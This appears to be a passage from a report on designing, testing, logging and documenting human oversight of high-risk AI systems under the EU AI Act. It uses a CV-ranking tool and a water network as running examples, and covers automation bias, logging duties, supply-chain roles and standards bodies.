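Designers are most likely to overlook the condition that concerns the overseer's intentions. A recruiter who must fill a post quickly and watch for unfair rankings has two jobs that can conflict. If a form requires her to justify each override, she may become more careful, but she may also learn to accept doubtful rankings because accepting them needs no explanation. The EDPS adds that people hesitate to override a system when they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Designers could instead ask for a short reason in a sample of cases, whether she accepted the ranking or overrode it.

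*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on what makes jobs motivating. It argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though designers may still be unable to stop someone with bad intentions.

Article 14 covers the conditions unevenly. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Almost nothing in the article corresponds to intentions. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list in Article 14(4) doesn't mention the system's input, although an overseer often needs it to recognise a mistake. In zone 5 of the water network, the only problem was the faulty input.

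The weakness of the four conditions is that they set no threshold for how fully each must be met. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. Gaube and colleagues instead judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A provider needs both approaches. It can find out whether oversight is failing only by measuring results, and the conditions then help it find out why.

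### Checklist or experiment?

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe checklists and experiments as two ends of a range.

An overseer could satisfy every item on an auditor's checklist and still catch almost none of the system's errors. The auditor would ask whether someone has told her about her tendency to trust AI output too much, whether she has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Such a checklist is also never complete, because an auditor could always add items about skills, shift lengths or working conditions. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a provider can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

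In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A provider can also compare several designs this way. Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but small firms often lack people who know how to run them. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and it is unclear whether a provider must repeat the test after every update or change of staff.

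The share of errors that overseers catch is also hard to measure because errors are rare. Suppose a provider wants to know this share to within 10 percentage points, and the true figure is about 60%. By the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, it needs roughly 92 wrong outputs. To encounter that many, the overseers have to review about 1,840 outputs if 5% are wrong, or 9,200 if 1% are wrong. The provider needs even more if the same few people make all the judgements.

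A provider could shorten the test by adding extra errors, but people who meet an error in every second case soon expect them and will probably catch more than they would at work. Anthropic's study avoided this by using a single dangerous command per session, which is why it needed over a thousand people. A smaller provider might place a few errors late in a normal shift, repeat this with different overseers, and accept a rougher estimate. Counting mistaken rejections in the same test takes almost no extra work, and the catch rate means little without them because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error.

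Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the answers are not clear enough. The possible harm might be a better basis for deciding whether to run an experiment, because a complete checklist can look clear even when overseers miss most errors.

### Being aware of a bias is not the same as resisting it

Article 14(4)(b) requires only awareness of automation bias, not its prevention. A person who knows that people trust machines too much can still accept a wrong suggestion. In the hiring and lending experiment, the generic AI influenced participants even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate.

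As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as merely a duty to display a notice. In their view, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 as a whole requires effective oversight.

This stretches the wording of paragraph 4(b), but it fits the article's purpose, since paragraph 4 exists to implement paragraph 1's requirement of effective oversight. The most defensible reading is probably that a provider can satisfy paragraph 4(b) with a notice but still breach paragraph 1 if its own tests show that overseers keep accepting obvious errors.

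Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls other causes of automation bias, such as workload, tiredness and time pressure. The firm behind the CV-ranking tool can design a careful review screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving recruiters only twenty seconds per CV. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent, trained and supported overseers should include awareness of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, but the Act's text does not settle the question.

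Proving a breach would be hard. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since the overseer may have weighed the evidence properly and been unlucky. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, while a court case may concern only one. Re-enacting the situation as an experiment would probably cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who review the working conditions. For example, an expert could assess a recruiter's attention from records showing that she confirmed 200 rankings at three seconds each.

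The narrow wording may also encourage the opposite failure. A provider that fears liability for automation bias could design its system to stress doubts about every output. The overseer would then act like the "suspicious" one in the table above, who catches 42 errors but rejects 285 good outputs. Those rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction in general, so that providers must also consider algorithm aversion and other biases. The draft oversight standard's heading on testing for automation bias would partly serve this aim, though it names only that bias.

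### Is imperfect oversight worth having?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), one of the best-known criticisms of oversight duties, predates the Act. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what such policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and to support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review of that justification and democratic approval.

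Defenders of oversight reply that it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to "prevent or minimise" risks. The overseer who catches 30 of 50 errors has done this, provided that her mistaken rejections do little harm. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people recognised a system's errors, including one in a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and others of decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores. Good design can also help. In one approach that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

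Whether oversight works also depends on what the overseer is expected to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three tasks, each harder than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with the AI to reach a better result than either could alone. Much of the disappointing evidence concerns the last two. The water network's overseer may be poor at spotting a drifting sensor but still be indispensable when the AI system shuts down.

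Some reasons for oversight don't depend on how many errors overseers catch. Corrêa and colleagues link oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to have considered her case, even if that person would rarely have changed the result. This argument works only if the person did consider the case, and an overseer who approves 97% of what she sees may not have.

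Green's objection applies whenever a provider or an agency relies on oversight to catch more errors than it does, even if oversight catches some. Suppose the CV-ranking firm's risk assessment assumes that recruiters will catch 95% of the tool's errors, so that two or three out of 50 errors get through. If tests show that recruiters catch 60%, then 20 get through, and the firm has to reduce the remaining risk in some other way or stop treating it as acceptable.

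## What must be tested, logged and written down about the interaction?

A provider's risk assessment might assume that recruiters catch 95% of a tool's errors when they actually catch 60%, and the provider would only find this out by testing. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to manage risks and test the system, Article 11 requires them to document how it meets the Act's requirements, and Article 12 requires them to make it record events during use. Interaction designers can supply much of the evidence providers need, because they study what people do with a system.

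### Predicting how people will use a system

Article 9 in effect sets an order of preference for dealing with risks. The provider should remove or reduce a risk through the design as far as technically feasible, add controls for what remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the recruiter who rejects CVs without reading them, the provider could leave out the button that rejects everyone below a chosen rank, make her confirm before she rejects 170 people at once, or warn against the practice in the manual. The warning is the weakest of these measures, so a provider that relies on it alone should be able to explain why.

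The provider must give "due consideration" to the deployer's expected knowledge, experience, education and training, as in the 2021 proposal, and to the "presumable context" of use, which the final Act added. It may start from assumptions, but Article 9 requires it to evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after the sale. If the provider assumed that recruiters would read every CV and finds from those data that they open one in seven, it has to revise its assessment.

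CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for this article, adds that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional and that providers must consider all types of relevant users. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The provider of the water system would therefore decide for itself how many missed warnings are acceptable.

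Designers have three established methods for replacing assumptions with evidence:

- **Task analysis** breaks a job into steps and asks what each step demands. A recruiter with 200 applications and two hours has 36 seconds per CV. The design team can predict from this, before it has drawn a single screen, that she will lean on the ranking.
- **Usability tests** show whether the prediction is right. The team gives recruiters a realistic deadline and counts how many of them open a CV below rank 30.
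- **Field studies** reveal what nobody thought to test. Observers in an HR department might find that recruiters export the ranking to a spreadsheet and send it to the hiring manager, who never sees the warnings and uncertainty ranges that the firm carefully put on the screen.

Article 9 also requires providers to test a system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have already defined. In many usability tests, a team watches five or six people, fixes what confused them and tries again, without any pass mark. This is a good way to improve a design but weak evidence that the design is good enough. A provider will probably need several of these small rounds, followed by a larger test with a threshold set in advance.

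### Testing on real applicants

The Act requires no permission for a laboratory test with invented CVs or a test of the water system in a simulator. Stricter rules apply to testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulated environment. CEN notes that a usability study can be such a test, so a designer who lets recruiters try a prototype on real applications may have to follow the stricter rules.

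Article 60 originally covered real-world tests of only the listed high-risk uses (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*). The amended version also covers products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices (Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*). For Section B products, such as cars, a new provision lets Member States allow real-world tests under frameworks they adopt themselves (Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a*).

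Under Article 60, the provider must write a testing plan that sets out the objectives, methods, people and places involved, duration and monitoring. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the test, with a summary of the plan. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it explains why.

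Qualified people must also oversee the test effectively, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the prototype's outputs. A team therefore can't test the ranking on real applicants before it has built the override function.

Test participants must give informed consent under Article 61. According to SpringLex's *Article 61* (2024), the provider must first give them "concise, clear, relevant, and understandable" information about matters such as the test's aims, conditions and possible inconvenience. It must also tell them how to ask for an output to be reversed, and that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage.

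Consent is a problem in recruitment because an applicant may fear that refusing will cost her the job, and a recruiter may feel that her employer has already decided for her. European data protection authorities have long doubted that employees can freely consent to what their employer wants. It is safer to run the prototype on applications the employer has already decided on, so that its ranking can't affect anyone. This may count as a simulation and fall outside Article 60, but the firm still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for using the applicants' data.

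### What goes into the technical documentation

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The right-hand column of this table suggests what a design team could contribute to the items that concern interaction.

| Item in Annex IV | Possible contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Basic description of the user interface | Annotated screens, including alarms and failures |
| Instructions for use | The text, and evidence that deployers understood it |
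| Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | A record of decisions and rejected alternatives |
| Assessment of the human oversight measures needed, including aids to interpreting the output | Results of tests with overseers |
| Test procedures, metrics and signed, dated reports | Usability reports |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Task analysis and field notes |
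| Plan for monitoring after sale | A list of the overrides and complaints to review |

A few screenshots with captions would probably satisfy the item on the user interface. The item on oversight is more demanding because it requires an assessment, and a list of buttons doesn't assess anything. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* recommends design specifications that readers can trace to particular risks and requirements. An entry for the water network might look like this (the figures are invented):

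| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Feature | Warning when one pressure sensor disagrees with the others in its zone |
| Risk | A drifting sensor causes the AI system to raise the pressure until a pipe bursts. The overseer has 4 minutes to act after the warning. |
| User and context | One trained overseer at night, responsible for eight zones |
| Design choice | The warning sounds, shows every reading in the zone and offers to exclude the sensor |
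| Rejected alternative | Excluding the sensor automatically. With two faulty sensors, the system could exclude a sound one. |
| Test | 24 overseers, one fault each, late in a simulated night shift. Pass mark set beforehand: 90% respond correctly within 4 minutes. |
| Result | First design: 15 of 24. Revised design, with the readings inside the warning and 24 new participants: 22 of 24. |
| Remaining risk | Some overseers will miss the warning. A fixed limit on pump speed then slows the rise in pressure, and the software phones the engineer on call. |

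The revised design passes with 92%. But with only 24 participants, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 98% (95% confidence interval), and people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The provider would be unwise to rely on the warning alone, so the entry also mentions the pump limit.

The entry should include the rejected alternative of excluding faulty sensors automatically, because a new designer may well propose it in three years. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so the entry has to make sense to people who never met the original team.

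The provider must also keep the file up to date. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks providers whether they update it after changing the architecture or integrating third-party components. A change to the interface can matter just as much. If the firm moves the sensor readings to a separate page, for example, the figure of 22 out of 24 no longer describes the product.

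### Must the log include what the overseer did?

Article 12 (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

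The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6)). The firm will hold most of the logs if the CV-ranking tool runs in its cloud, while the water utility will hold most of them if it runs the software on its own servers.

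Article 12 lists required log entries only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Some papers apply these requirements more widely. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding compliance gaps, treats the operator's identity as a mandatory field in logs generally. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system records which customer organisation used its AI but not which person. The paper calls this a gap, citing the rule on identifying the people who verify results. Under the wording of Article 12, it is a gap only if the company's system performs remote biometric identification.

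*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. It proposes recording when authority passes between person and system, when oversight takes place, how misunderstandings are repaired and who is responsible for the final decision.

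This would produce better logs, but Article 12 does not require all of it. The provider has to decide which events are relevant to the three purposes. An override is clearly relevant, because it may indicate that the system made a dangerous mistake. Opening a CV is relevant if the risk assessment lists leaving CVs unread as a foreseeable misuse. Response times hardly need to be logged separately, since anyone can calculate them if the log records when a warning appeared and when the overseer acted.

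Logging does not replace oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that they are separate duties, under Articles 12 and 14 respectively. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight if it doesn't show how the events relate to each other. For example, "Pump 3 set to 60%" is of little use unless the log also shows whether the AI system or the overseer changed the setting, and in response to which warning.

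### Investigating incidents without monitoring staff

Suppose a pipe in zone 5 bursts after a sensor fault. The log shows this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:10 | Sensor 5-12 starts to drift |
| 02:12 | The warning sounds |
| 02:15 | The overseer opens the zone 5 screen |
| 02:17 | She reduces the pump speed, one minute too late |

If the log contained only the warning and the change of speed, an investigator would know only that she took five minutes to respond. The entry at 02:15 shows that she took three minutes to look and two to decide. The provider should therefore examine the alarm, and perhaps the staffing, before it redesigns the zone screen. The investigator also needs to know which version of the interface she was using, since an update may have moved the readings.

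The same data would let a manager compare overseers by speed every month, which could make the system less safe. An overseer who knows that her employer times her responses may acknowledge warnings before she understands them, and a recruiter whose employer counts opened CVs can open each one for a second, so the log would make their oversight look diligent when it wasn't.

Logs about identifiable staff are personal data, so the GDPR applies. The employer needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, may collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and may not keep it longer than necessary. National employment law can add limits. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer used AI to evaluate recruiters from their logs, that would itself be a listed high-risk use.

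Removing names from the log doesn't always protect people's identities, because if only one person works at night, anyone with the rota can identify her. Restricting access to the log probably protects her better. This table shows one possible compromise. The second column is an interpretation, since the Act does not mention most of these events.

| Event | Does Article 12 require it? | How to limit surveillance |
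| --- | --- | --- |
| Override or stop | Almost certainly, when it bears on a risk | Record the role on duty, and keep names in a separate file |
| Warning that nobody acknowledges | Probably | The same |
| Opening a case or screen | Only if failure to look is a foreseeable risk | Delete it after the minimum period unless there is an incident |
| Response time | Not as a separate figure | Give managers averages for the whole team |
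| Reviewer's identity | Only for remote biometric identification | Open the file of names only to investigate an incident |

Recording identity can be worthwhile even where the Act does not require it. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, under which audit logs should record who approved an AI system's security-critical actions, and when. The leak-repair agent in the water network can cut off a hospital's water, so recording who approved that step seems justified. The agent's work also involves a repair company and a parts supplier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that when a workflow crosses organisations, they have no shared mechanism for combining the evidence, which complicates compliance with the GDPR.

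### The draft standard on logging

The planned harmonised standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for public enquiry in May and is still a draft. iTeh Standards lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to listed uses.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. That reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both the definition and the draft's introductory examples of events, such as changes in sensor values, accuracy, security status and data quality, focus on the system. The only heading in the contents list about the people who review results is in the part on remote biometric identification.

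However, the draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. A warning that nobody answers would fit this definition, so designers can argue for logging it.

The draft also requires the provider to choose a level of traceability based on the intended purpose and possible hazards. If a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. For example, a rejected applicant may not learn for a year that the tool penalised career gaps, and by then someone else has the job.

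Providers will also need ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, because the draft refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one relates it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence* now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and its European version as a final draft.

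The European drafts are not yet fully consistent with each other. CEN's risk management draft still refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old title, which included transparency and human oversight.

### Cards and templates

Researchers have developed several formats to help providers with the documentation.

Use case cards are the closest to ordinary design work. They adapt the use case diagram, a common software engineering method, and record who takes part, what happens step by step, what can go wrong and which misuses are foreseeable. One sample card describes an app that tells people with impaired vision what is around them. Because the card lists everyone involved, it includes the strangers whom the camera records as well as the user. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) notes that use case cards leave out technical information and the details of risk management.

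The AI Cards format summarises a system in nine sections and has a second version that software can read. One section covers human involvement. For both the people who use the output and the people subject to it, the card records whether their involvement is intended, whether they interact with the system actively and whether they have been informed. It also records how much control they have, such as whether they can opt out of an output, challenge it, correct it or reverse it later. The sample card for an exam-monitoring system lists a student at the webcam as an intended subject and somebody who walks through the room as an unintended one. A designer who fills in this section early can notice, for instance, that rejected applicants have no way to correct anything.

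*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive format. It has separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents its own work and refers to the rest. The application template has a section on human oversight that covers override options, user training and the system's limitations. Lucaj and colleagues recommend keeping each version of the documentation unchanged, so that people can later reconstruct what was true at the time.

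| Format | Who tested it | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use case cards | 11 scientists working on EU digital policy rated sample cards | Fairly easy to understand (4.1 out of 5) |
| AI Cards | 23 postgraduate students, some with senior jobs, answered a survey | Usability score of 66.3 out of 100 |
| TechOps | 15 people, mostly from industry, gave interviews | Useful guidance, but too much for some |

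A score of 66.3 is slightly below 68, which usability researchers usually treat as average. It also reflects what the students expected after a presentation, not experience of documenting a product. The TechOps interviews come closer to practice, but the participants were mainly researchers, developers and managers, and none was listed as an interaction designer. None of these tests measured whether a format improved a product team's documentation or design.

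### Does paperwork displace design work?

Documentation takes time that designers could otherwise spend with users. Seven of the 15 people Lucaj and colleagues interviewed worried that templates covering the whole life of a system would overwhelm practitioners who deal with only one part of it. Lucaj and colleagues concede that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain.

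A more serious objection is that good documentation does not prove good design. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance, used a language model to write realistic technical documentation from a short description of an AI system and a compliance profile to match. A provider could use the same method to produce an impressive account of usability tests that never took place. Signed and dated test reports make this riskier for the provider, but an authority would have to ask for the underlying data to be sure the tests happened.

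The burden seems modest so far, mainly because many organisations have barely started. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners, and 47% of them spent less than ten hours a month on obligations under laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR. Most of their organisations were still preparing and relied on manual checklists. With so few respondents, these figures are only a rough indication. The work will presumably increase before December 2027.

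The best argument for documentation is that it makes people justify their choices. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) includes a question about why a solution without AI is not good enough, which the Act does not require developers to answer. The question arose in discussions with certification bodies, and the paper concludes that developers should prefer a simpler solution unless they have a sound reason for a complex one. One of Lucaj and colleagues' interviewees was concerned about having to define uses outside a system's scope, because developers find it hard to predict inappropriate use. That difficulty is a good reason to ask developers to define those uses, since Article 9 requires the provider to make such predictions anyway.

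This defence works only if the team writes the entry while it can still change the design. In the water network example, the provider had to redesign because only 15 of 24 overseers met the pass mark set before the test. If the provider had written the entry after release, it could have chosen a pass mark of 60% and changed nothing. A practical rule would be to write the risk and the pass mark before the test and the result straight afterwards, using no more than a page per feature.

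The original Article 11, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, lets small and medium-sized firms provide the information in Annex IV on a simplified form. The Commission must create this form for small and microenterprises, and notified bodies must accept it. The European Commission's *Article 11* shows that the 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the small and medium-sized class but have fewer than 750 employees. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms and should not suddenly come under the rules for large enterprises as they grow.

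The time the form saves will depend on how much detail the Commission asks for on subjects such as oversight. The form simplifies only the documentation, so a small firm that sells a CV-ranking tool must still assess foreseeable misuse, test the tool before sale and build in logging.

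## Who has to do the design work, and who decides what is enough?

A small firm that sells a CV-ranking tool might license a language model from one company, pay an agency to design the interface, and sell the product to employers who then rearrange the interface. The AI Act places duties on providers, deployers and a few other kinds of company, but it never mentions designers. Whoever designs the recruiter's interface, the provider must ensure that a person can oversee the system through it.

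### One screen, four companies

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Influence on the recruiter's screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for firms that build on it | Whether the product has anything from which to calculate uncertainty |
| CV-ranking firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Meet Articles 8 to 15 and show that it has done so | What it orders from the agency, and which settings employers get |
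| Design agency | None of its own | Those in its contract | Layout, wording and controls |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system | Settings, staffing and time per CV |

The Act still affects the agency indirectly. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Screen designs plausibly count as a service or a component. The firm should therefore order the agency's test results and the reasons for its design choices along with the screens, because it will need them for the technical documentation. It should also arrange for further work from the agency, which it may need if overseers miss too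 many errors in testing.

The European Parliament and Council added AI models to this list in July 2026, so the model maker clearly needs such an agreement too. They also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine on "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies services, so the fine would probably fall on the CV-ranking firm, while the agency's main risk is a claim from its client. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, so a designer who publishes a confirmation dialog under such a licence does not need an agreement with the providers that use it.

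Real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's roles suggest, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out. A company can also have several roles. For example, if the agency starts selling the finished tool under its own name, it becomes a provider.

For chatbots, the design work again falls mainly on the provider. The law firm Covington, summarising the Commission's May draft on Article 50, says providers bear the "upstream obligations", starting with the design of the interactive system. An employer that only switches on the CV tool's chat panel does not have to write the AI notice itself.

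### When does an employer become the provider?

Article 25(1) lists three cases in which another company takes on the provider's obligations, which the European Commission summarises in its draft guidelines on classification:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

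The employer that screens CVs with a general office assistant falls under the third case. The CV-ranking tool is high-risk from the start, so its buyers need to watch for the other two cases. A substantial modification is an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The answers in this table apply that test to changes an employer might make, but they are interpretations because the Commission is still preparing its guidelines on Article 25.

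| What the employer does | Does it become the provider? |
| --- | --- |
| Changes the colours and the order of columns | No |
| Hides the uncertainty range with a setting the provider supplies | Not if the provider's assessment covered that setting, though the employer may be ignoring the instructions for use |
| Builds its own dashboard and leaves out the control for restoring rejected applicants | Very probably, because the change affects human oversight |
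| Uses the scores to decide whom to make redundant | Yes, because this is a new purpose |
| Puts its own logo on the tool | On the literal wording, yes, unless a contract allocates the obligations differently |

An employer that becomes the provider must carry out its own conformity assessment and write its own technical documentation. An HR department that built a dashboard in an afternoon is unlikely to expect this. The original firm no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), this help can include handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

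The exception for providers that clearly ruled out high-risk use probably does not help the CV-ranking firm, because its tool was already high-risk when it went on sale.

The firm can prevent many of these problems by how it designs its settings. A layout editor could let employers move the override button but not remove it. It could also mark which settings the conformity assessment covered, so that an administrator knows when she is about to go beyond them.

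### Oversight for a workplace the provider has never seen

Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. The provider designed the interface for a nurse with her own monitor, who can mark a ranking as wrong with one click. The hospital has little space, so it mounts one large screen on the wall. A nurse who disagrees with a ranking now has to walk to a shared keyboard to mark it as wrong, and she doesn't do this on a busy night.

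The hospital has not changed the software, so it probably hasn't become the provider. It also hasn't ignored the instructions if they don't cover monitors. The provider tested its design properly with nurses at desks. Oversight has failed, but it is hard to say who broke the law.

The Act does little to ensure that this kind of information gets back to the provider. Deployers must monitor the system and report risks, and providers must collect data after the sale, but under Article 72 deployers only "may" supply such data. Nobody has to tell the provider about a wall screen or a shortage of nurses. The medical device manufacturer that Crabtree and colleagues describe had a similar problem with where customers placed its screening system.

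Training may not close the gap. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The stricter duty to assign competent and trained overseers remains, but even a well-trained nurse cannot intervene if the control is out of reach.

The best legal tool here may be the definition of intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use". The provider could state that each nurse needs a screen and an input device within reach. The hospital would then know before buying the system that using only the wall screen departs from the instructions. The provider first has to find out which conditions matter, and visiting three or four hospitals of different sizes would probably reveal more than another round of tests at its own office.

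### Who decides what "effective" means?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, Article 13 requires its operation to be "sufficiently" transparent, and both use the word "appropriate". Several bodies can specify what these words mean, but with different legal weight.

| Who | Through what | Legal weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEN and CENELEC | Harmonised standards | Voluntary, but following one that the Official Journal cites gives a presumption of conformity |
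| Commission | Common specifications, if suitable standards are missing | The same presumption; a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent |
| Commission | Guidelines | Not binding |
| Market surveillance authorities | Decisions about particular systems | Bind the company concerned, which can challenge them in court |
| National courts | Judgments | Bind the parties; courts can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice |
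| Court of Justice | Interpretation of the Act | Final throughout the EU |

Guidelines are not binding, but Article 99(1) requires Member States to take them into account when they implement the rules on penalties. A provider that followed the guidelines would have a good argument against a fine, even if a court later read the Act differently.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can interpret it. But a judgment on what "effectively" means is probably years away, since the duties for listed uses apply only from December 2027 and a case must then go through an authority and a national court. Until then, standards and guidelines will largely determine what providers build.

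### Should technical committees answer these questions?

The argument for standards is mainly practical. Lawmakers could hardly specify how to test an alarm screen for a water network, but a committee of specialists can write a test procedure and revise it when research improves. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, uncertainty will persist, particularly for small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department.

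Critics object that some of the questions settled by standards are not technical. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions, and that a system can't satisfy them all at once. Choosing one for a standard on bias also means choosing who bears the disadvantage. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. It argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors, including rules on preventing violations of fundamental rights.

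The group took its case to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group complained that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes, and that the Commission has failed to ensure a balanced representation of interests. The European Commission had already replied, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that all participants must respect.

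The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission had taken concrete steps. The title of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates that she still asked for more transparency. The outcome doesn't show that the committee is balanced.

Civil society does have a place on the committee. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, for which about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered. Consumer organisations, trade unions, small-business associations, equality bodies and children's rights organisations were among those taking part. The newsletter doesn't report how many of the 200 they sent, or how much they influenced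 the drafts. A task group on inclusiveness surveyed the participants on topics such as the interests they represent and their knowledge of fundamental rights, then proposed ways to make the work more inclusive.

Standards bodies also face outside checks. The Commission assesses each draft it has requested before public comment begins, and it found that the cybersecurity draft needed improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity. People who do not belong to a standards body can comment during a public enquiry. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications where harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Access to finished standards has improved since the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but the drafting remains confidential.

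Standards seem well suited to questions of method, such as how many overseers to test and how to count their mistakes. They are a poor way to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants society should accept. However, keeping such decisions out of standards does not make them more democratic. The draft standard on risk management lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, with fewer outsiders involved than on a standards committee. If critics want elected bodies to decide, lawmakers or the Commission will have to set some of these limits.

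### What is ready, and what the Commission has promised

No harmonised standard yet covers the interface duties. In December 2025, the committee expected the enquiry on a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight to open on 23 January 2026. It later split the draft, and the oversight part came out more than six months after that date. Commission representatives attributed much of the delay in the standards programme to a shortage of technical expertise. HCI researchers could supply some of that expertise and can still comment on the transparency part when its enquiry opens.

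The European Parliament's research service says that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The model maker in the CV example can follow a code of practice, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission has also promised several sets of guidelines:

- **The requirements themselves.** The amended Article 96 calls for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These could say most about oversight and transparency, but the Act sets no deadline for them.
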